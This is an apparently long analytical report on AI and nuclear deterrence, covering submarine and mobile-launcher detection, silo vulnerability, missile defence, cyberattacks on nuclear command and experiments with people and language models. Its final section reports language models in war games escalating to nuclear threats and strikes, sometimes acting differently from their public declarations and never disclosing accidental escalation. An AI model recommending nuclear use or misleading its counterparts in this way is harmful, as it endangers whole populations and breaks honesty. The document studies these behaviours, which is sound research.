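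Satellites could search the whole ocean without needing a starting point. Radar satellites can sometimes see the disturbance a submarine leaves on the surface, but the chance drops sharply in high wind or when the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect even a stationary submarine. Pimpale estimates that it can currently reach a depth of about 200 metres and concedes that clouds block it. Stefanick calculates that a satellite passing at 7,000 metres a second would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a hull ten metres wide. That is feasible, but any other object of that size would register as a submarine, so cheap decoys could overwhelm the system.

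Underwater drones could in principle follow a submarine once something else has found it, but they lack the endurance. Stefanick describes a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source, which could run for 30 hours at 19 kilometres an hour (560 kilometres) or 12 days at about half that speed (2,780 kilometres). Missile submarines stay out for months. Small nuclear power plants would solve this problem. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks they might take a year or more to develop, whereas Stefanick sees them as a possibility over 20 years or more.

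Geography makes finding submarines a different problem for each country. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", waters near home that their own ships, aircraft and seabed sensors protect, so the United States knows roughly where to search, but searching there is dangerous. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article. But Soviet submarines were noisy then, and the US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022.

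China is probably the most exposed of the three. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) says that no other country's submarines come near those of the United States in quietness and reliability. But a retired US Navy intelligence officer testified in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. Stefanick expects new technology over the next 20 years to help the side hiding submarines more than the side searching for them, because sensors and drones are easier to install and supply near home than in an enemy's waters.

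### Mobile launchers

Launchers are much easier to see, because radar satellites can image trucks at night and through cloud. Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can get through, and that photographs from parades in Beijing could help train recognition software. AI could narrow down where each launcher might be. An attacker would then need fewer warheads, because in most unclassified models it bombards the whole area where a launcher could be hiding.

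The area where a mobile launcher could be grows with the square of the delay between locating it and striking it. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, compared with about 310 after ten minutes. (The real areas are smaller, since trucks mostly keep to roads.) Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 would therefore cut the number of warheads needed by a factor of about nine. The attacker would need continuous coverage and fast missiles as well as good software to achieve this.

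The countermeasures are old and cheap. A country can cover stretches of road with netting, build decoys, use tunnels and bridges, or move its launchers when satellites are out of view. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied an earlier American plan for radar satellites and concluded that simple measures made it doubtful the satellites could track the launchers persistently, though the size of the US arsenal meant China couldn't count on its missiles surviving. Pimpale agrees that metal mesh over patrol routes could defeat radar and could be put up within months, but he argues that this would replace a cheap mobile force with a fixed and expensive network of shelters.

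He also points out that Russia and China keep their truck-mounted launchers in garrisons in peacetime. If an attack came without warning, they would be at known locations, along with most of the bombers and many of the submarines. A disarming strike would be easiest then, but under the first-strike inequality, a state has little reason to attack in calm times. In a crisis, fear would give a state more reason to attack, but the launchers would already be on the road.

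### Silos and launch on warning

Silos have become vulnerable without much help from AI. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, the chance was about 90%, according to the Belfer Center's summary. Better gyroscopes, accelerometers and other guidance parts account for much of the improvement. The following results are for an attack on 200 silos, assuming each warhead has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others.

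| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying a given silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20 | practically zero |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The third row has only recently become possible. Press, in his chapter for the National Institute for Defense Studies, explains that planners could once send at most two missile warheads at each target, because the warheads risked destroying one another. Greater accuracy has much reduced that danger. The table still overstates the attacker's chances, since a fault in shared guidance software would make many warheads miss at once. But the table helps explain why CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* considers China's forces more vulnerable than their number of warheads suggests, since much of their recent growth has been in silos.

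Accuracy also weakens the taboo against using nuclear weapons, because leaders might find a less deadly strike easier to order. The radius a nuclear explosion destroys grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance means a warhead needs only one-eighth the yield. The miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, which cuts the necessary yield to about one sixty-fourth. Smaller warheads that explode in the air produce little fallout, and Pimpale thinks a strike might kill tens of thousands of people where Cold War plans would have killed millions.

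All this assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. To launch on warning, a country has to detect the attack, pass the data to its leaders, let them decide, send the order and get the missiles clear of the silos. A delay at any step could mean the missiles are destroyed before they launch. Missiles fired on low, fast trajectories from submarines near the coast could reach inland silos in about ten minutes, and Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. Pimpale calls striking before the other side can launch the most mature part of a disarming strike and the part that depends least on AI. It isn't enough on its own, because submarines don't have to launch on warning to survive.

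### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence is at present far too small to make up for gaps in the rest of the plan. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If the defenders fired four at every incoming warhead, they would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but they would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. They would have about a 63% chance of stopping all 11. A single submarine can carry many times that many warheads, and decoys would use up interceptors too.

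AI could help tell warheads from decoys, predict trajectories and perhaps design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy noted that the software would have to learn from data from enemy missile tests, and that rivals could manipulate those tests to mislead it. Radar is improving faster. According to Press, a new semiconductor has made US naval missile-defence radars 35 times more sensitive, which lets a few ships cover an area the size of a continent, though he still doesn't expect impenetrable defences.

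The United States is pursuing a far larger shield called Golden Dome. Pimpale compares it to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan for interceptors waiting in orbit, which Washington abandoned because of its cost. Interceptors in space could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small share would be in reach of any one launch, and Pimpale's scenario calls for about 100,000 satellites. In June 2026, he described the country as still working towards Golden Dome. In late 2025, Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

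Pimpale's case therefore rests on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses any arms race. It would win if AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. He expects AI to make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, because most of the work in aerospace is intellectual.

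Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. At two American launch companies, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% went to building and launching the product. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut production costs by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that components could become much cheaper as well. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a country building 100,000 interceptors would spread its research costs over all of them, so manufacturing would account for most of the total cost, and he is most uncertain about the move from prototype to mass production.

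Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a rival from sending nuclear weapons into ports on underwater drones, as Russia plans to do with Poseidon, or smuggling them in beforehand.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that better accuracy and sensing have made command systems especially vulnerable, but some remain very hard to destroy, such as bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Cutting communications might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it.

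Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Nuclear networks run a lot of old software, which almost certainly contains flaws, and AI is already good at finding flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated in 2026. Pimpale thinks the same ability could help an attacker confuse or delay a warning system, though he doubts anyone could hack one outright. Many of these networks have no connection to the internet, but this protects them only partly, since the Stuxnet virus was able to spread to isolated computers.

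Defenders gain from the same tools, and in this field they have some advantages. A government can run an AI system over its own source code repeatedly and fix the flaws it finds. An attacker usually has to work from an incomplete copy of the code. It can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, which would lead the defender to fix the flaw and might look like the start of a nuclear war. It also has to keep its access for months or years before using it, while the defender changes the software. But defenders are slow to make repairs, because engineers have to test each one thoroughly on a nuclear system, and the flaw stays open until they finish.

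Most of these obstacles make a cyberattack unreliable rather than impossible. An attacker that needs near-certainty could use one to give the rest of the strike a few more minutes, but could hardly risk its cities on the cyberattack working.

### Where the analysts part ways

Lieber and Press reject the premise that hiding and hardening will continue to protect nuclear arsenals. Their argument requires only continued progress in accuracy and sensing, not an AI breakthrough. They accept that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons, but expect weaker ones to struggle. They also warn against further cuts in nuclear arms, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

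Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that sensors will improve but reject the premise that defenders will not adapt. Each detection method has countermeasures, many of them low-tech, and an attacker has to overcome all of them on the first attempt. Edward Geist goes further, arguing that AI may improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Press replies that even sceptics concede that operators of nuclear forces will feel less sure of them.

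Pimpale accepts most of the countermeasures but rejects the premise that the two sides adapt at similar speeds. Stefanick's forecast depends on that premise, because he expects the United States, China and Russia to improve their undersea technology in parallel. If one country's AI did years of research in months, that country could answer each countermeasure before its rival had finished installing it. Pimpale estimates that such a country could acquire a disarming capability within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead.

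A country with mobile launchers should be able to keep ahead of an attacker's satellites, because covering roads takes months and the satellites take at least a year or two to deploy. Submarines are a greater worry. Pimpale estimates that a new class would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI, while an attacker could build a network to find the existing submarines in two to four. Until the new class was ready, the defender would have to rely on decoys, jamming and different patrol routes.

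The size of the American lead over China, which he put at about seven months, is a bigger problem for his argument. A rival seven months behind would have the same research tools long before a programme of two to five years was complete. He expects the gap to widen as laboratories guard their secrets more closely and AI speeds up its own development. This may happen, but studies of sensors or missiles cannot settle it because it depends on the speed of future research.

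Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a sudden jump in AI could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". They argue that a rival would see new satellites, interceptors and ocean sensors being deployed and would have time to respond, but might not notice software that extracts more from data a country already collects. The most dangerous breakthrough would therefore be one that needs little new hardware. Mobile launchers are more exposed to such a breakthrough than submarines are, because the satellites that can detect launchers largely exist already.

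Analysts also disagree about what would count as success. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that standard, some leaders would accept a lower figure than the 99.5% for each submarine.

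The defender's precautions carry risks even if a disarming strike never becomes possible. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could become less confident that it can retaliate if an enemy can reliably locate its submarines. A worried government might delegate the authority to fire, build more warheads, or drive its launchers faster. Winter-Levy points out that such steps make a force harder to destroy but also make an accident more likely.

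## Experiments with people: machine threats, machine advice and escalation

A government might automate its nuclear launch decision to guarantee retaliation, or to make threats in a crisis it started. Experiments can test whether such a threat would work on the people it targets. They can also show how readily people accept a machine's advice, and how experienced officials behave towards a rival that uses AI.

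### The discarded steering wheel

Nuclear threats against another nuclear state are hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite ruinous retaliation. Some scholars conclude that nuclear weapons deter attacks on the homeland and are useful for little else. Schelling argued that a leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still put pressure on an opponent by raising the chance that one starts. He imagined two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, but if he moves towards the edge, where he might slip, the other has a reason to give in. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. By the same logic, a driver could win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it.

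Older ways of committing to a threat, such as putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting field officers fire them, leave the launch decision to a person who might refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated system comes closer to removing that choice, because a computer will follow its program even if the result is suicidal. But a leader would still have to build the system and switch it on, and could secretly keep an override, so the target might doubt the threat anyway.

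### British voters and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three preregistered survey experiments, which means that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty obligation to defend. Vladimir Putin then tries to keep NATO out with one of three threats:

- The ambiguous threat warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and mentions that Russian radar and satellites could detect it.
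- The explicit threat is that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so.
- The automated threat is the same, except that Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon on their own when they detect a NATO attack.

The first experiment, in September 2023, included 800 British adults. They all read the ambiguous threat, and then a random half read the explicit threat and the other half read the automated one. The second, in February 2024, included about 1,060 adults and used milder wording, without the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read all three threats, with the last two in random order. To measure each threat's credibility, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red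 line. To measure its effectiveness, they said whether Britain should join in crossing that line.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared the ambiguous threat with the two nuclear ones. In the first public sample, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the ambiguous threat to 56% after a nuclear one. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%.

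Automation had a further effect on the public. In the first sample, respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. With the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin was in control. In the second sample, respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

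Among the MPs, the pattern was the other way round.

| Average answer of the 117 MPs | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO holds back | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

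The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the one Putin controlled, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 117. The result is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but Schwartz and Horowitz compared these two threats on three outcomes, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.017. So the evidence that automation would sway politicians is suggestive at best. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 article for policy readers, Schwartz and Horowitz introduce the study by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That describes the first public sample well, but not the MPs.

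Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, because nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they backed down if the threat was automated and unprecedented.

The answers about accidents fit the first explanation better than Schelling's logic. A calculating target should care about how much extra risk it runs by crossing the line. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived risk of crossing the line by about 12 points, but it also raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch if NATO held back by about 13 points, so backing down would have reduced the danger by no more than before. For the MPs, the gap between the two risks was about 12 points when Putin decided and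 11 when the machine did. If automation made people more willing to give in, it probably did so through dread or doubt, because the extra danger of defiance hardly changed.

Nuclear threats also produced a public backlash. Compared with the ambiguous threat, both the automated nuclear threat and the one Putin controlled made people see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not increase the backlash on these measures. Schwartz and Horowitz think the explicit threat had already shifted opinion about as far as it would go. An aggressor who had decided to make a nuclear threat would therefore provoke little extra foreign hostility by automating it, and the hostility would take years to lead to new weapons.

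Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could hardly be so sure about a rival's software, so this detail made the threat more credible than it would be in practice. Participants also said what they would support when no city was actually at risk and the prime minister would make the decision. Weeks after the MPs answered, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine, but leaders have reasons to sound firm in public that an MP filling in a survey doesn't have. A real crisis could also make people more cautious or more defiant than they expect.

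### Taking advice from a machine

Officials are more likely to encounter AI as an adviser than as a threat. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

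How likely people were to change an answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The likelihood was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25% for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got every one wrong switched over 25% of the time.

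Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. The task was also so hard that participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had little ability to judge the answer themselves.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, the young members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In just the rounds where the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the figures are 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets also switched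 nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging for armed forces that want to train people to use AI, but the cause is uncertain. West Point may teach good judgement about machines, or it may admit students who already have it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was far more familiar. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

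Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that the cadets' training had not eliminated "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust a machine that deserves trust. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

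Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn recount that failures in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in units that routinely relied on the automated settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

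The experiments may understate the danger of automation bias with highly accurate systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The AI in the aircraft task was right only about half the time, and nobody used it for long. An officer whose warning system has been right for years would have much more reason to stop checking it.

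There is less evidence on serving officers, who would use these systems. Kahn and colleagues mention earlier studies of US military samples by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment on trust in AI. They summarise the findings as showing that participants trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Stated views about oversight are weaker evidence than how people act when they have seven seconds to decide.

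### War games with human players

In war games, people make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reported on a game with AI and autonomous systems in which the speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, a non-nuclear version of giving up control to make a threat credible. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason comes from earlier research by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose players tended to respond with less force to the loss of a remotely piloted drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. That restraint makes a drone less effective as a tripwire, but it also makes losing one in a crisis less dangerous. RAND called its work exploratory, and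 one game can show that escalation can happen this way but not how often it would.

A more recent game, the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), dealt with deterrence by denial. It explored how long-range underwater drones could help the United States deter or counter Chinese military action against Taiwan. The drones did well at surveillance, countering mines and swarm attacks at chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. *Aquatic Tiger* concluded that they would be useful only if the United States deployed them in large numbers, and that even then they would not be decisive.

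CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came closer to a controlled experiment. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played a fictional nuclear power whose ally was under attack by another nuclear power. The rival followed a script that escalated each round. Only one of the two groups, chosen at random, knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government.

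The two groups differed little in how they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and force, which parts of the rival's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The one significant difference came in the last round, after widespread conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know retaliated harder, though still without nuclear weapons. Some of the latter argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

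CSIS takes the similar results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design can't support that conclusion, because no group faced a rival without AI. The sample was also too small for the lack of a difference to be strong evidence. With about 15 people in each group, a statistical test would usually detect a difference as large as 25% versus 75%, but would miss most smaller ones. With six comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is also roughly a one in four chance of at least one false positive, so the difference in the last round could be due to chance. The finding is still plausible, because players who are unsure what a rival's machines can do have a reason to probe them. CSIS calls for larger games with more kinds of players, including people from outside the United States.

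Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a larger series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some teams had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with such a tool launched a nuclear attack.

In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider describes many games in which players who feared losing their own command system wanted algorithms alone to decide on a nuclear counterstrike. The games were short and stressful, and the players rarely specified how the system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. A real government would have to settle those questions first, which would give its engineers and officers time to object. The players turned to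 automation because they expected to lose control anyway, not to frighten anyone into backing down. This fits Horowitz's prediction that insecure nuclear states would be the most likely to automate.

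## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

War games with experienced officials are expensive, and most produce only a few dozen results. A language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times. Some researchers hope to learn about crises this way, but most studies so far examine the models themselves, because armed forces have started using them for planning and analysis.

### How a model plays a leader

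A researcher writes a prompt that gives the model a country to lead, describes the crisis and lists the available actions. The model replies with an action and usually some written reasoning. A program works out what happens next, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again for the next move. At the end, the researcher scores how far each side escalated.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used this method to simulate eight fictional nations over 14 days. In each game, a single model played all eight. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. In the prompts, the researchers said that the actions would have real effects and didn't mention a simulation.

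All five models escalated to some degree, most of them even when the game began without a conflict. They built up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, however, that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The scoring scheme gave −2 points for a peaceful step such as opening negotiations and 60 for a nuclear strike, so it took 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one strike. A few extreme choices can therefore produce a high average. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models.

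### Models compared with experts

Judging whether a model is too aggressive requires knowing what people would do in its place. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. In the game, a US carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team advises the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the team plans a response. The options did not include nuclear weapons. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams, including their discussions.

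For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them was not statistically significant. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining differences were toward more aggression and others toward less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon pick targets. Lamparth and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive than experts, though later papers sometimes cite the study as showing that they are. Simulating a longer discussion first made the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive and closer to those of the human teams.

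The models were much worse at imitating disagreement. Their simulated players made short statements and rarely argued, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious flaw if planners want to replace human players with models, since one reason to run a war game is to find out how different people would react. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

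### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne put newer models in a longer and more dangerous game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The models chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting line, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures, and ten nuclear ones.

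On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, declared a public intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won immediately if its lead was large enough. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

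| Highest level reached, as a share of 14 appearances per model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use are upper limits. Payne's ladder ranks threats against cities above tactical strikes, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would still count as having used tactical nuclear weapons. The same ambiguity appears in public accounts of the work. Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, whereas King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios.

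All-out war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. The rule creates the kind of risk that Schelling illustrated with mountaineers roped together near a cliff edge. A player who stays at nuclear levels for ten turns, with a 10% chance of an accident each turn, has about a 65% chance of at least one. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, and the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

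One of these cases occurred in a game of up to 20 turns between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, in which the loser's government would fall. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 declared that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it declared a direct nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional offensive. In its written reasoning, Gemini interpreted this as a sign of bluffing and predicted all-out conventional war next. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which its reasoning described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule raised this by three steps to an attack on the capital and other population centres, and the game ended. GPT-5.2 had accurately declared its nuclear campaign that turn, but each side saw the other's declarations only after moving.

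Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for restraint, though he allows that this may not have been intentional. A player that had no such plan and just avoided nuclear weapons until defeat was a turn or two away would have made the same moves. GPT-5.2's written reasoning can't establish whether it had a plan either, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

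Deadlines coincided with a large change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with one, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. One involved a warning of imminent nuclear attack, another the threatened overthrow of the government, and a third a contest in which the winner would take everything. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes. He does report that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

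No model chose any of the eight concessions. Their mildest action was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but a simpler explanation is that under the game's rules a concession lost territory and gained nothing in return. Real leaders concede partly because fighting on would kill their citizens, and the game deducted no points for those deaths.

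### The same question asked five times

Each choice in a game depends on many earlier moves, so it is hard to tell which part of the situation led to it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

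In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both of these models are Chinese. Choosing at random would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

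All five answers to an escalation prompt were the same only 43% of the time. A model that gave its most frequent answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers about as often (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44), but at least four of its five answers would agree on 84% of prompts. The observed figure was 67%, so some prompts drew steady answers while others drew answers much closer to an even split. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

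The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers advising North Korea and 10% of those advising the United States. Warning that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect their nuclear policies rather than bias. Some states do threaten early nuclear use, and in a sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

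The list of options also limited what the models could recommend. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows whether experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models, or how consistently the experts would answer.

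### Prompts and languages

Changes to a model's prompt or settings can also make it escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to think through ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is, cut the score by 48%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

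No nuclear strikes occurred with the de-escalation prompt, but there had been few without it, about six strikes across ten games by the study's averages. Escalation still built up over the 14 days, though to a lower level. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that, and the scores don't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well.

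The language used can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that alone had nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Launching guaranteed an immediate win without retaliation. When the country was already winning, so that a launch was pointless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% and 17%. The gap was much smaller when the country was losing badly, at 97% and 90%.

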